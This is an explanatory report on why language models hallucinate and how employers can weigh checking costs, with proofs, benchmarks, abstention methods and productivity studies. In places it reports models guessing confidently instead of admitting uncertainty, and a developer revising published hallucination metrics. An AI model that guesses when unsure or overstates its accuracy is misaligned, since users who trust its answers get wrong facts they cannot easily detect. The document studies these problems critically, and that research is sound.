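An employer who cannot count the errors that workers miss might prefer an assistant that makes none. Many researchers call hallucination unavoidable, but for different reasons. Some cite a proof that no computer program can answer every question correctly. Others cite a statistical result about facts that rarely appear in the training text, or the practice of testing models in ways that reward guessing. The proof has little effect on a workshop, and developers could change their tests. The result about rare facts matters more there, because a technician may ask about an obscure part.

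### No program can be right about everything

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a diagonal argument, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to compare infinite sets. Suppose three models answer three yes-or-no questions, and somebody writes the answer key after seeing their answers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | yes |
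| Model B | yes | yes | no |
| Model C | no | no | no |
| Answer key | no | no | yes |

The answer key contradicts model A on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3, so every model gets at least one question wrong. A fourth model would also get one wrong, because the writer could add a fourth question and contradict the model there. Xu and colleagues do the same with infinite lists of questions and models, and the list of models includes each model at every stage of its training. More training does not help, because the better-trained model is already on the list. In a stronger version, the key for each question contradicts every model listed up to that point, so each model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

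None of this shows how often a model errs in practice, because the diagonal argument uses an answer key constructed to contradict the models' answers. Engineers choose the torque for a bolt without regard to what a language model would say. Infinitely many errors can also be rare in use. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, and no technician will type one. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, describes a proof by Suzuki and colleagues that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data and suitable algorithms. This is compatible with the diagonal argument because the remaining errors can fall on questions that people almost never ask.

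Some problems are too hard for a model to solve in the time it has. One example is choosing crates from a long list so that their weights add up exactly to a given load. If computer scientists are right that no fast method exists, a model that always answers quickly must get some of these problems wrong.

Xu and colleagues conclude that LLMs should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids, such as a knowledge base or human control. This advice may be sound, but their theorem supports it only weakly. A rule-based system is also a computer program, so one can write an answer key that contradicts it in the same way. Xu and colleagues also accept that the theorem does not cover a model that can look things up, because the proof assumes that the model learns only from examples of questions and answers.

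### Facts that appear only once

Developers first train a model to predict text, producing a base model, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a base model must make up facts of this kind at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain that this rate is roughly the "missing mass", the probability that the next true statement from the same source does not appear in the training text.

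Alan Turing found a way to estimate the share of statements missing from a training text by counting those that appear exactly once. Suppose the text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. With so many single mentions, many other birthdays are probably missing, and about 200 of the next 1,000 mentions from the same source would give birthdays that the text doesn't contain.

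Training makes a base model reproduce these proportions. If it gave too little probability to unfamiliar birthdays, its predictions would be worse, and training would correct it. This is a weak form of calibration, like that of a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches the share of rainy days. The model in the example therefore puts about 20% of its probability on birthdays it has never seen. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and no pattern shows which is which, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false dates. In short:

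Hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − corrections that are small for a very large training text

The bound explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong. Every capital appears many times in the training text, so the share of capitals that appear only once is zero. The torque for a rare fitting, printed in a single manual, may appear only once, so models are more likely to get it wrong.

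The bound fits references to books and articles less well. These references usually appear in many places, so the bound would predict few errors, yet models are notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. The bound is therefore a minimum, and the real error rate can be much higher.

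Their more general theorem relates a base model's error rate when writing statements to its error rate when judging whether statements are true. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with random false ones in equal numbers, where the model counts as accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Its error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on this test, again with some corrections. A better model can avoid some of these errors. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly found one. Reasoning would not, however, reveal a birthday that was never published.

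Das and Srivastava show that a model will very probably hallucinate if it gives probability to statements outside its training text, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone does not remove the problem. Their proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has never seen 14159 + 26535 can still work out the answer. Bolt torque values are somewhere in between, because they depend partly on the bolt's size and material and partly on what the manufacturer decided.

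### A model can decline to answer

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and does calculations, such as 3 + 8. It responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates if the database is correct. This system is very similar to the torque lookup program.

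Developers could also train an assistant to decline when it is unsure, but most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth appeared to rate it below a fair answer containing factual errors.

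SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how misleading accuracy can be. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The researchers propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

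| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 9 = 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 |

An employer can set a confidence threshold for the assistant by comparing the time a correct answer saves with the time a wrong one wastes. Suppose a technician spends ten minutes checking the manual when the assistant refuses to answer, and four hours on rework when a wrong torque value goes unnoticed. A correct answer then saves ten minutes, while an unnoticed wrong one wastes 230 (240 minutes of rework minus the ten saved). The loss is 23 times the gain, so the assistant should answer only if the probability that it is correct is above 23/24, or about 96%.

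The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit, so they suggest stating the penalty in the question to let the model adjust. In their test, four leading models of the time generally refused more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. When told that a wrong answer would lose them 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by refusing every question.

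Some benchmarks now penalize hallucinations. Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. The same company's version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

### What abstaining costs

A model can avoid every error by refusing every question, but then nobody would use it. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) considers how many questions a program can answer if it never errs. The program must reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to each question. Logicians have long known that, for a sufficiently rich formal theory of arithmetic, no such program can say "yes" to every statement the axioms prove and "no" to every statement they disprove. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms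 settle.

The theorem does not apply to every subject. A procedure can settle every statement in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and the same is true of questions about what a finite torque table lists. Imamura also notes that the result does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate or have to abstain.

In practice, abstaining is costly mainly because a model cannot tell exactly which of its answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple precaution on SimpleQA. Each model answered the question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system replied "I don't know". The published scores imply these results per 100 questions, give or take a point for rounding:

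| | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | No answer, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, then 61 | 28, then 9 | 1, then 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49, then 42 | 44, then 14 | 7, then 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49, then 36 | 47, then 15 | 4, then 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, then 34 | 30, then 20 | 33, then 46 |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every correct answer it lost. That is worthwhile where errors have serious consequences, but it lowers a model's accuracy score, so a developer competing on that score has a reason to leave the check out. The check also left between 9 and 20 wrong answers. A model that strongly associates a rare part with a common one may give the same wrong torque twice.

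Better methods can reduce the number of correct answers lost in filtering out wrong ones. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to decide which answers from a small model, Qwen3-14B, to show. On a set of trivia questions, a filter based on the model's own confidence showed answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The trained component showed answers to 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. Per 1,000 questions, that means about 108 more correct answers and about the same number of wrong ones, around 45. On another set of questions, however, the trained component did worse than refusing to answer any of them. It had been trained on trivia, and a workshop that tuned a similar filter on engine questions could not assume that it would work for wiring.

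Models also fail to use some of what they have learned. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) studied ten small models on answerable and unanswerable questions. It measured whether each model was about to start an answer or a refusal. This separated the two kinds of question fairly well, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Some components inside the models pushed towards an answer early in the calculation, and others pushed towards refusal later, often too weakly. A small add-on that read these components raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points and refused far fewer answerable questions. Some hallucinations therefore look fixable without teaching the model any new facts.

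### Error rates in late 2026

Leading models have improved quickly on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health, engineering and software. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero. The top score was 33 in spring 2026 and 44 in September. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still reached 54 by the start of November.

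The published scores also make it possible to work out how often two leading models were wrong or gave no full answer.

| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Correct | Wrong | No answer or a partial one | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, had the highest accuracy of any model tested, but compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, it gave nearly two additional wrong answers for each additional correct one. Excluding partial answers, Gemini was right about 93% of the time when it answered, and Fable about 76%. With the 9-point penalty, Gemini would still score above zero and Fable far below it, although Fable might refuse more often if it were told about the penalty. An office that uses an assistant to gather ideas might prefer Fable, but for torque values, Gemini's more frequent refusals are worth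 more than Fable's additional correct answers.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, although only about 5% of all its answers were wrong. Fable's works out at about 70%. A low rate does not require accuracy, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which was far from the top for both accuracy and net score.

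Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement to show that OpenAI gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% on the day of the announcement, then changed it to 2%, and then changed it back. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most test results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the setup. A change of that size could halve or double a rate of 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card, the technical report OpenAI publishes with a model, contains hardly any details of this test and omits the number of questions. OpenAI's 4.2% is therefore not comparable with the 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

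None of these numbers measures an assistant's error rate in a workshop. AA-Omniscience uses difficult questions, so its rates are probably too high for routine ones. It tests what a model remembers, so it does not cover an assistant that reads the manual first. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both mark answers as right or wrong, regardless of how much damage an error would do. Short factual questions also reveal little about how a model handles long procedures, where it can leave out a step.

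### What search and retrieval change

Many workplace assistants, including the Cessna assistant, use retrieval, so the model has to copy a fact from a supplied page instead of remembering it. A torque value that appears in only one manual is hard to learn from training but easy to read off the page, so the birthday argument is much weaker for these assistants. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations.

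Some of the remaining errors occur when the search program fails to find a page the model needs. In the Cessna test, it missed about 7% of the needed pages. At that rate, 1,000 questions that each needed one page would produce about 70 misses. If the model declined to answer in 90% of those cases, it would still invent 7 answers, and if it declined in only half, it would invent 35. A model trained to guess on tests may guess here too. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, small models often leaned towards answering even when, as in the antenna case, the passages did not contain the answer.

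Checking whether a page contains the answer should still be easier for a model than judging whether it remembers a fact correctly, because the evidence is in front of it. An employer can also improve the search program, which is usually easier than changing the model. But retrieval does not prevent miscalculations, and it cannot correct a misprint in the manual. Web search brings in pages that nobody at the company has checked. It also does not guarantee that a source is real, since Copilot's invented football match came from a search.

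### What an employer can assume

An employer can eliminate hallucination for a fixed list of questions. When a technician asks for a torque setting, the software can use a language model to identify the part, then print the torque from a checked table, or "part not found" if there is no entry. The model might still pick the wrong part, so the program should display the part number next to the torque. Restricting the software to a fixed list gives up much of what makes an LLM assistant attractive. Bowen Xu objects that an intelligent system should be able to answer questions whose answers nobody has written down, and that it can be wrong whenever it goes beyond what it has learned. A second model can catch some of these errors, but it will also meet cases unlike any in its training.

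For open-ended questions, an employer should assume that some wrong answers will remain. It can reduce them with a better model, better retrieval and a higher threshold for answering, though a higher threshold also means that workers have to look up more answers in the manual. The employer has to measure the remaining error rate on its own questions, and confirming a very low rate takes a lot of testing. If an assistant answers 300 typical questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the employer would need about 30,000 correct answers in a row, and would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

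## Does a more accurate assistant make work safer, or only faster?

Suppose an update cuts the error rate of a workshop's assistant from 10% to 1%. If the technicians keep checking its answers as carefully as before, a tenth as many errors will get into their work. But technicians who notice the improvement will probably check less, and the gain in safety depends on how much less they check.

### How long a sensible worker checks

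*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a worker should check an assistant's draft to lose the least time overall. The draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, the worker needs κ minutes on average to find it and R minutes to repair it. If the worker misses it, somebody loses c minutes later. In the main example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so somebody loses ten hours to a missed error.

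The chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). If κ is 5, a five-minute search finds 63% of errors, a ten-minute search finds 86% and a fifteen-minute search finds 95%. Each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before.

Finding an error saves c − R minutes, or 590 in the example. At the start of a search, the chance of finding one is about q/κ per minute. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q/κ × (c − R) is greater than 1, which means:

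q > κ/(c − R) = 5/590 ≈ 0.85%

The longer the worker searches, the less likely the draft is to contain an undiscovered error. The worker should stop once that probability falls to 0.85%, because another minute of checking would then lose more than it saves. That point comes after κ × ln(q/0.85%) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this formula to four error rates. Its last column adds up checking, repairs and the later losses from missed errors.

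| Error rate of the assistant | Checking per draft | Catch rate | Missed errors per 1,000 drafts | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 minutes |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 8.5 | 11.6 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 | 3.0 minutes |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the worker saves more than eleven minutes of checking per draft, but the same number of errors gets through. The catch rate is low at 1% because a longer search would waste more time than it saved, not because the worker is careless. Fewer errors get through only when the error rate drops below 0.85%, where the worker stops checking.

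Above that threshold, the number of missed errors depends on how hard they are to find and how much damage they do. If κ fell to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would halve to 0.42%, and the number of missed errors would also halve. If a missed error cost 100 hours instead of ten, a sensible worker would keep checking until the risk fell to 0.08%.

### When the check is a single lookup

A technician either looks up a torque value or doesn't. In the earlier example, a lookup takes five minutes and a wrong value leads to four hours of rework, so checking is worthwhile when the assistant is wrong more than 5/240, or about 2.1%, of the time.

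With an assistant that is wrong 3% of the time, a technician who wants to save time should check every answer, and no wrong torque value gets through. If the error rate falls to 1%, the same technician should stop checking, and 10 wrong values per 1,000 reach the aircraft. The average time per answer falls from 5 minutes to 2.4, but the improvement in accuracy has made the work less safe.

This happens only because the calculation counts a wrong torque as four hours of rework. If the technician also counts the risk that a bolt fails in flight, c rises and the threshold falls. If c averaged 5,000 minutes per wrong torque, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the technician should keep checking the improved assistant.

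### What over-trust costs

So far the worker has known the assistant's true error rate. Suppose instead that the rate is 10% but the worker believes it is 1%. With the original figures for κ, R and c, the worker checks each draft for less than a minute.

| Average minutes per draft | Worker who knows the rate is 10% | Worker who believes it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and repairs | 13.3 | 1.0 |
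| Later cost of missed errors | 5.1 | 50.8 |
| Total | 18.3 | 51.8 |

A manager who timed the work would see the second worker finish each draft twelve minutes sooner. But missed errors take up about 46 minutes more, so over-trust wastes 33.5 minutes per draft overall. Distrust wastes much less time. A worker who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses about 7 minutes per draft to unnecessary checking.

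Before a worker can safely stop checking, they need evidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. For 95% confidence, they have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors, because a run that long without an error would occur only 5% of the time if the rate were exactly 0.85%. If one draft contains an error, they have to audit about 560 in total and find no others.

The audits also have to be more thorough than ordinary checks, because a draft with an overlooked error would seem error-free. In this example, even a fifteen-minute search misses 5% of errors, and 352 such searches take 88 hours.

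### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that each draft has at most one important error, that repairs always work and that the worker never mistakes a correct statement for an error. The number of missed errors was constant under the model's formula for the search, but not when Lijo tried other patterns of detection. In all 12 comparisons, however, the over-trusting worker still took no more time and let through at least as many errors, and in 11 of them the worker was faster and let through more errors.

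In another version, the worker stops at the first error instead of reading the whole draft. Missed errors then rise as the assistant improves, from 6.0 per 1,000 drafts at a 30% error rate to 7.7 at 10% and 8.4 at 2%.

The least realistic assumption may be that κ stays the same when the assistant improves. Developers probably remove the obvious errors first, so the rest could be harder to find. If the error rate halved from 10% to 5% while the average search time doubled to 10 minutes, the threshold would rise to 1.7%, and a sensible worker would miss twice as many errors as before.

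### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model in an experiment with no human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, checked one-page briefs, each containing nine financial figures about three companies. Some briefs contained a planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every line. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

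In 120 reviews, the instructions gave the true error rate. In 96% of them, the reviewer looked up either nothing or all nine lines. It usually checked nothing when the error rate was 2%, and always checked everything when the rate was 10% or more. A full check caught every planted error, so the task was closer to the torque lookup than to a gradual search, and the experiment could not show whether missed errors stay constant.

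The test of over-trust used 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. When the instructions gave the correct rate, no wrong figure remained in the finished briefs. When they gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. By the test's stated time values, understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

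The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked at a line that would have exposed the problem, and missed errors only in drafts where it had not looked at one. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it said the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

The results fit the over-trust calculation, but they come from a single model whose instructions stated the costs, and it largely did the calculation it was given. A technician is given no such figures and may not think about costs at all.

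Another part of the experiment shows that checking can be wasteful. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs without making any errors of its own. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long, and it prevented no errors. 140 clean briefs are enough to put the error rate below about 2.1%, under the 4.5% at which a full check would be worthwhile.

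### People looking for rare errors

When errors are rare, people may check less than they should according to the model. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching through images often miss rare targets. Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated decision aids, compares checking AI output with airport security in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Kansas Press Association. Screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they can easily conclude that a rare threat isn't there.

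Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied a related problem, often called complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable. Feigh adds that a check that finds no errors can feel unproductive, so people may gradually become less vigilant. A technician who checks fifty torque values in a row and finds them all correct has spent about four hours confirming the assistant's answers.

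Given these findings, people probably catch a smaller share of errors from a more accurate assistant. The studies do not show how much smaller that share is for LLM assistants, because their participants searched images or supervised automated equipment. A user of an LLM assistant can look up a source, but a fluent explanation can also mislead them. In the lung-tissue trial, pathologists seldom adopted the AI model's errors even though those errors were rare, so a low error rate does not always make professionals careless.

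A large enough improvement in accuracy makes work safer even if users catch a smaller share of the errors. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, missed errors can increase only if users were catching more than 90% of errors before. In most experiments people caught far fewer, so a tenfold improvement would probably make their work safer even if they then stopped checking. A small improvement is less certain to help. If the error rate falls from 3% to 2% while the catch rate drops from 50% to 20%, missed errors rise slightly, from 15 to 16 per 1,000.

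A different problem arises when an assistant searches for rare events, because most of its reports can be false alarms even if it is rarely wrong. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski imagines an assistant that reads the daily news for a type of crisis that occurs on one day in 1,000. It makes a mistake on 1% of days, either missing a real crisis or inventing one. Over 100,000 days, it would report 99 of the 100 real crises and about 999 that never happened. Ten out of eleven reports would be false alarms, and somebody would have to check every report. A workshop that used a 99% accurate assistant to search inspection records for a rare type of crack could have the same trouble.

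### How to count the time saved

The title *Counting the Bandages* refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but one morning spent two minutes bandaging a cut. To account for such setbacks, Lijo proposes measuring how long the finished work takes and how many errors it contains, both with and without the assistant.

- Time saved is the share of the usual working time that the assistant removes. If a task takes 60 minutes on average without it and 42 with it, the time saved is 30%.
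- Extra missed errors are the increase in the share of finished work that contains an error. If that share rises from 2% to 5%, the assistant adds three missed errors per 100 tasks.
- The break-even cost is the number of minutes saved per task divided by the extra missed errors per task. Here it is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes.

In this example, the assistant is worth using if a missed error wastes less than ten hours. The 64 minutes in the earlier comparison of two invented tools was the same kind of break-even point. In the consultants' experiment, the break-even point works out at only about 48 minutes, so GPT-4 was worth using on that task only if a client could correct a wrong recommendation in less time than that.

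Some tools make work slower but better. Lijo cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case but scored higher on clinical reasoning. A hospital might accept the extra time for better reasoning, but it would miss the benefit if it measured only speed.

### Programmers who felt faster

People are not good at judging how much time an assistant saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI tools were allowed.

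The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

Screen recordings showed that when programmers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. For a task that took 119 minutes with AI instead of the usual 100, that would be about 11 minutes. Checking therefore took substantial time but probably does not explain the whole 19-minute delay.

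The estimate is fairly uncertain because it comes from only 16 programmers. When Lijo reanalysed the data with a method designed for small groups, the interval just included zero. The data are also compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. Programmers who had used AI took about 15 minutes to fix their work after a colleague's review, compared with 10 minutes when they hadn't, but that difference could be due to chance.

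Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. These programmers knew their large, old projects very well, which made it harder for AI to help them. Their tools mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

A second experiment, which METR (2026) began in August 2025, suggests that AI saves programmers time. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, although both confidence intervals include zero. The true saving is probably larger, because the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

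Other estimates are higher but less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, who reported a median threefold gain in speed. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question. This may be because workers use AI for many quick jobs they would otherwise have thought not worth doing. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the programmers had judged their speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

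METR (2026) used transcripts of work with a coding agent to estimate how much time seven of its staff had saved. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13 on the tasks the staff gave the agent. These figures are a rough upper limit for the effect on all their work, because people tend to give an agent the tasks it does well.

### How review limits the gain

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, estimates the effect of review. On the 220 tasks analysed, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. The estimate assumes that the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if the model's version is no better than the expert's own.

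| Model | Its work was better than the expert's | Speed before review | Speed after review and rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times faster | 0.87 times (slower) |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times faster | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times faster | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times faster | 1.12 times |

The expert becomes faster with each row because the better models' drafts need less rework, even though the models take longer to write them. If the expert instead keeps asking GPT-5 for new drafts until one is good enough, the gain rises to 1.39 times.

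Better models would save more time, up to a limit. With the same review time, a model whose work was good enough 80% of the time would make the expert about 2.1 times as fast. A model whose work never needed redoing would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing each result would still take 109 minutes. After that, the expert could save more time only by reviewing faster or skipping some reviews.

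The assumption of a full redo makes GPT-5 look worse than it was, since many drafts need only a small repair, but the assumption that reviewers catch every problem makes it look better. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When experts rated GPT-5's losing answers, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the answer would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use.

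### How much time workers spend checking

Decision-makers at British employers estimated that their staff spent 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI tools and almost as long, 2 hours 30 minutes, checking or redoing the results. UnlikelyAI, an AI vendor, commissioned the survey of 1,000 decision-makers, which Quinn reports in *AI Burnout Costing UK Firms £29 Billion A Year*.

The £29 billion in the headline is UnlikelyAI's estimate of what the checking costs large firms. The company counts all the time spent checking as lost, although some of it prevents errors that would have cost more. UnlikelyAI also has an interest in the result, because its chief executive argues that firms should sometimes use other, less fallible models.

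In the same survey, 99% said that their staff regularly check the output of general assistants such as ChatGPT. Employers are a poor source on unchecked use, since a worker who skips a check has little reason to tell the manager. The checks also ranged from a quick look to redoing some or all of the task by hand, which 20% reported.

### When a colleague pays for the missing check

When one worker saves time by skipping a check, the work can fall to somebody else. Lijo describes two analysts who each use an AI model to write a financial brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes. The second analyst spends 28 fewer minutes on the brief, but whoever receives it has to find the two wrong figures or suffer the consequences.

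Such work is commonly called "workslop", meaning AI-generated material that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the remaining work. *AI Debt* (2026) compares it to a debt that one person runs up and another has to repay. The recipients include judges, teachers, managers and clients, who must check, correct or reject it.

Skipping the check can make sense for the worker even when it is bad for the workplace. Suppose a missed error wastes 600 minutes in total, but only 60 of them fall on the person who made the draft. With κ at 5 and R at 10, checking saves that person time only if the error rate is above 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, while the threshold for the workplace is 0.85%. If the assistant is wrong 9% of the time, the worker saves time by checking nothing, and colleagues receive 90 errors in every 1,000 drafts.

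*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's records to show how much work can shift to colleagues. It covers 802 developers at the company, where the chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts them.

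Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month, and each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated tools took over much of the reviewing, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Given the doubled workload, some reviewers were probably reading less, although an approval without comment can also follow a careful reading.

Quality did not visibly suffer, as the developers had to undo or repair accepted changes about as often as before. This is good evidence against a large increase in obvious errors, but weaker evidence about silent ones, because developers fix a change only after someone notices that it is wrong. The company also had unusually good conditions for AI, with no limits on its use, so He and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound for other firms.

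*Vibe Coding* (2026) reports more worrying figures from a larger dataset, which covers 22,000 developers and comes from Faros, a vendor whose software measures the work of engineering teams. By May 2026, individual output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. More code naturally brings more bugs per developer, but the rise in incidents per pull request is harder to explain by higher output. Larger pull requests could account for some of it.

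### Why checking differs from writing

A worker who saves time on the first draft still has to think about it. Feigh explains that people who write something themselves usually know when it is finished. People who check something don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, so they have no clear point to stop. In the model, the worker stops when the remaining risk reaches 0.85%, but a real worker cannot see that number.

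People remember material they produced better than material they only read, according to a review of 86 studies that Feigh cites. A technician who works out a repair procedure will probably know it better the next time than one who has read and approved an assistant's version. Finding an error also creates more work, because the checker has to correct it and then check the correction.

Feigh compares working with an AI assistant to supervising a very fast intern who sounds equally confident whether the work is good or bad. Supervising takes different skills from doing the work, so people who are good at writing are not necessarily good at checking. Feigh therefore thinks employers who hold workers accountable for AI-assisted work must give them time, training and authority to verify it.

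Some studies of office work found real gains from AI, and Feigh cautions that the evidence does not establish a universal verification "tax". How long checking takes depends heavily on the task. A technician can compare a torque value with the manual in seconds if the assistant displays the right page, while a lawyer may need almost as long to check an argument as to write it.

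## What helps people notice errors?

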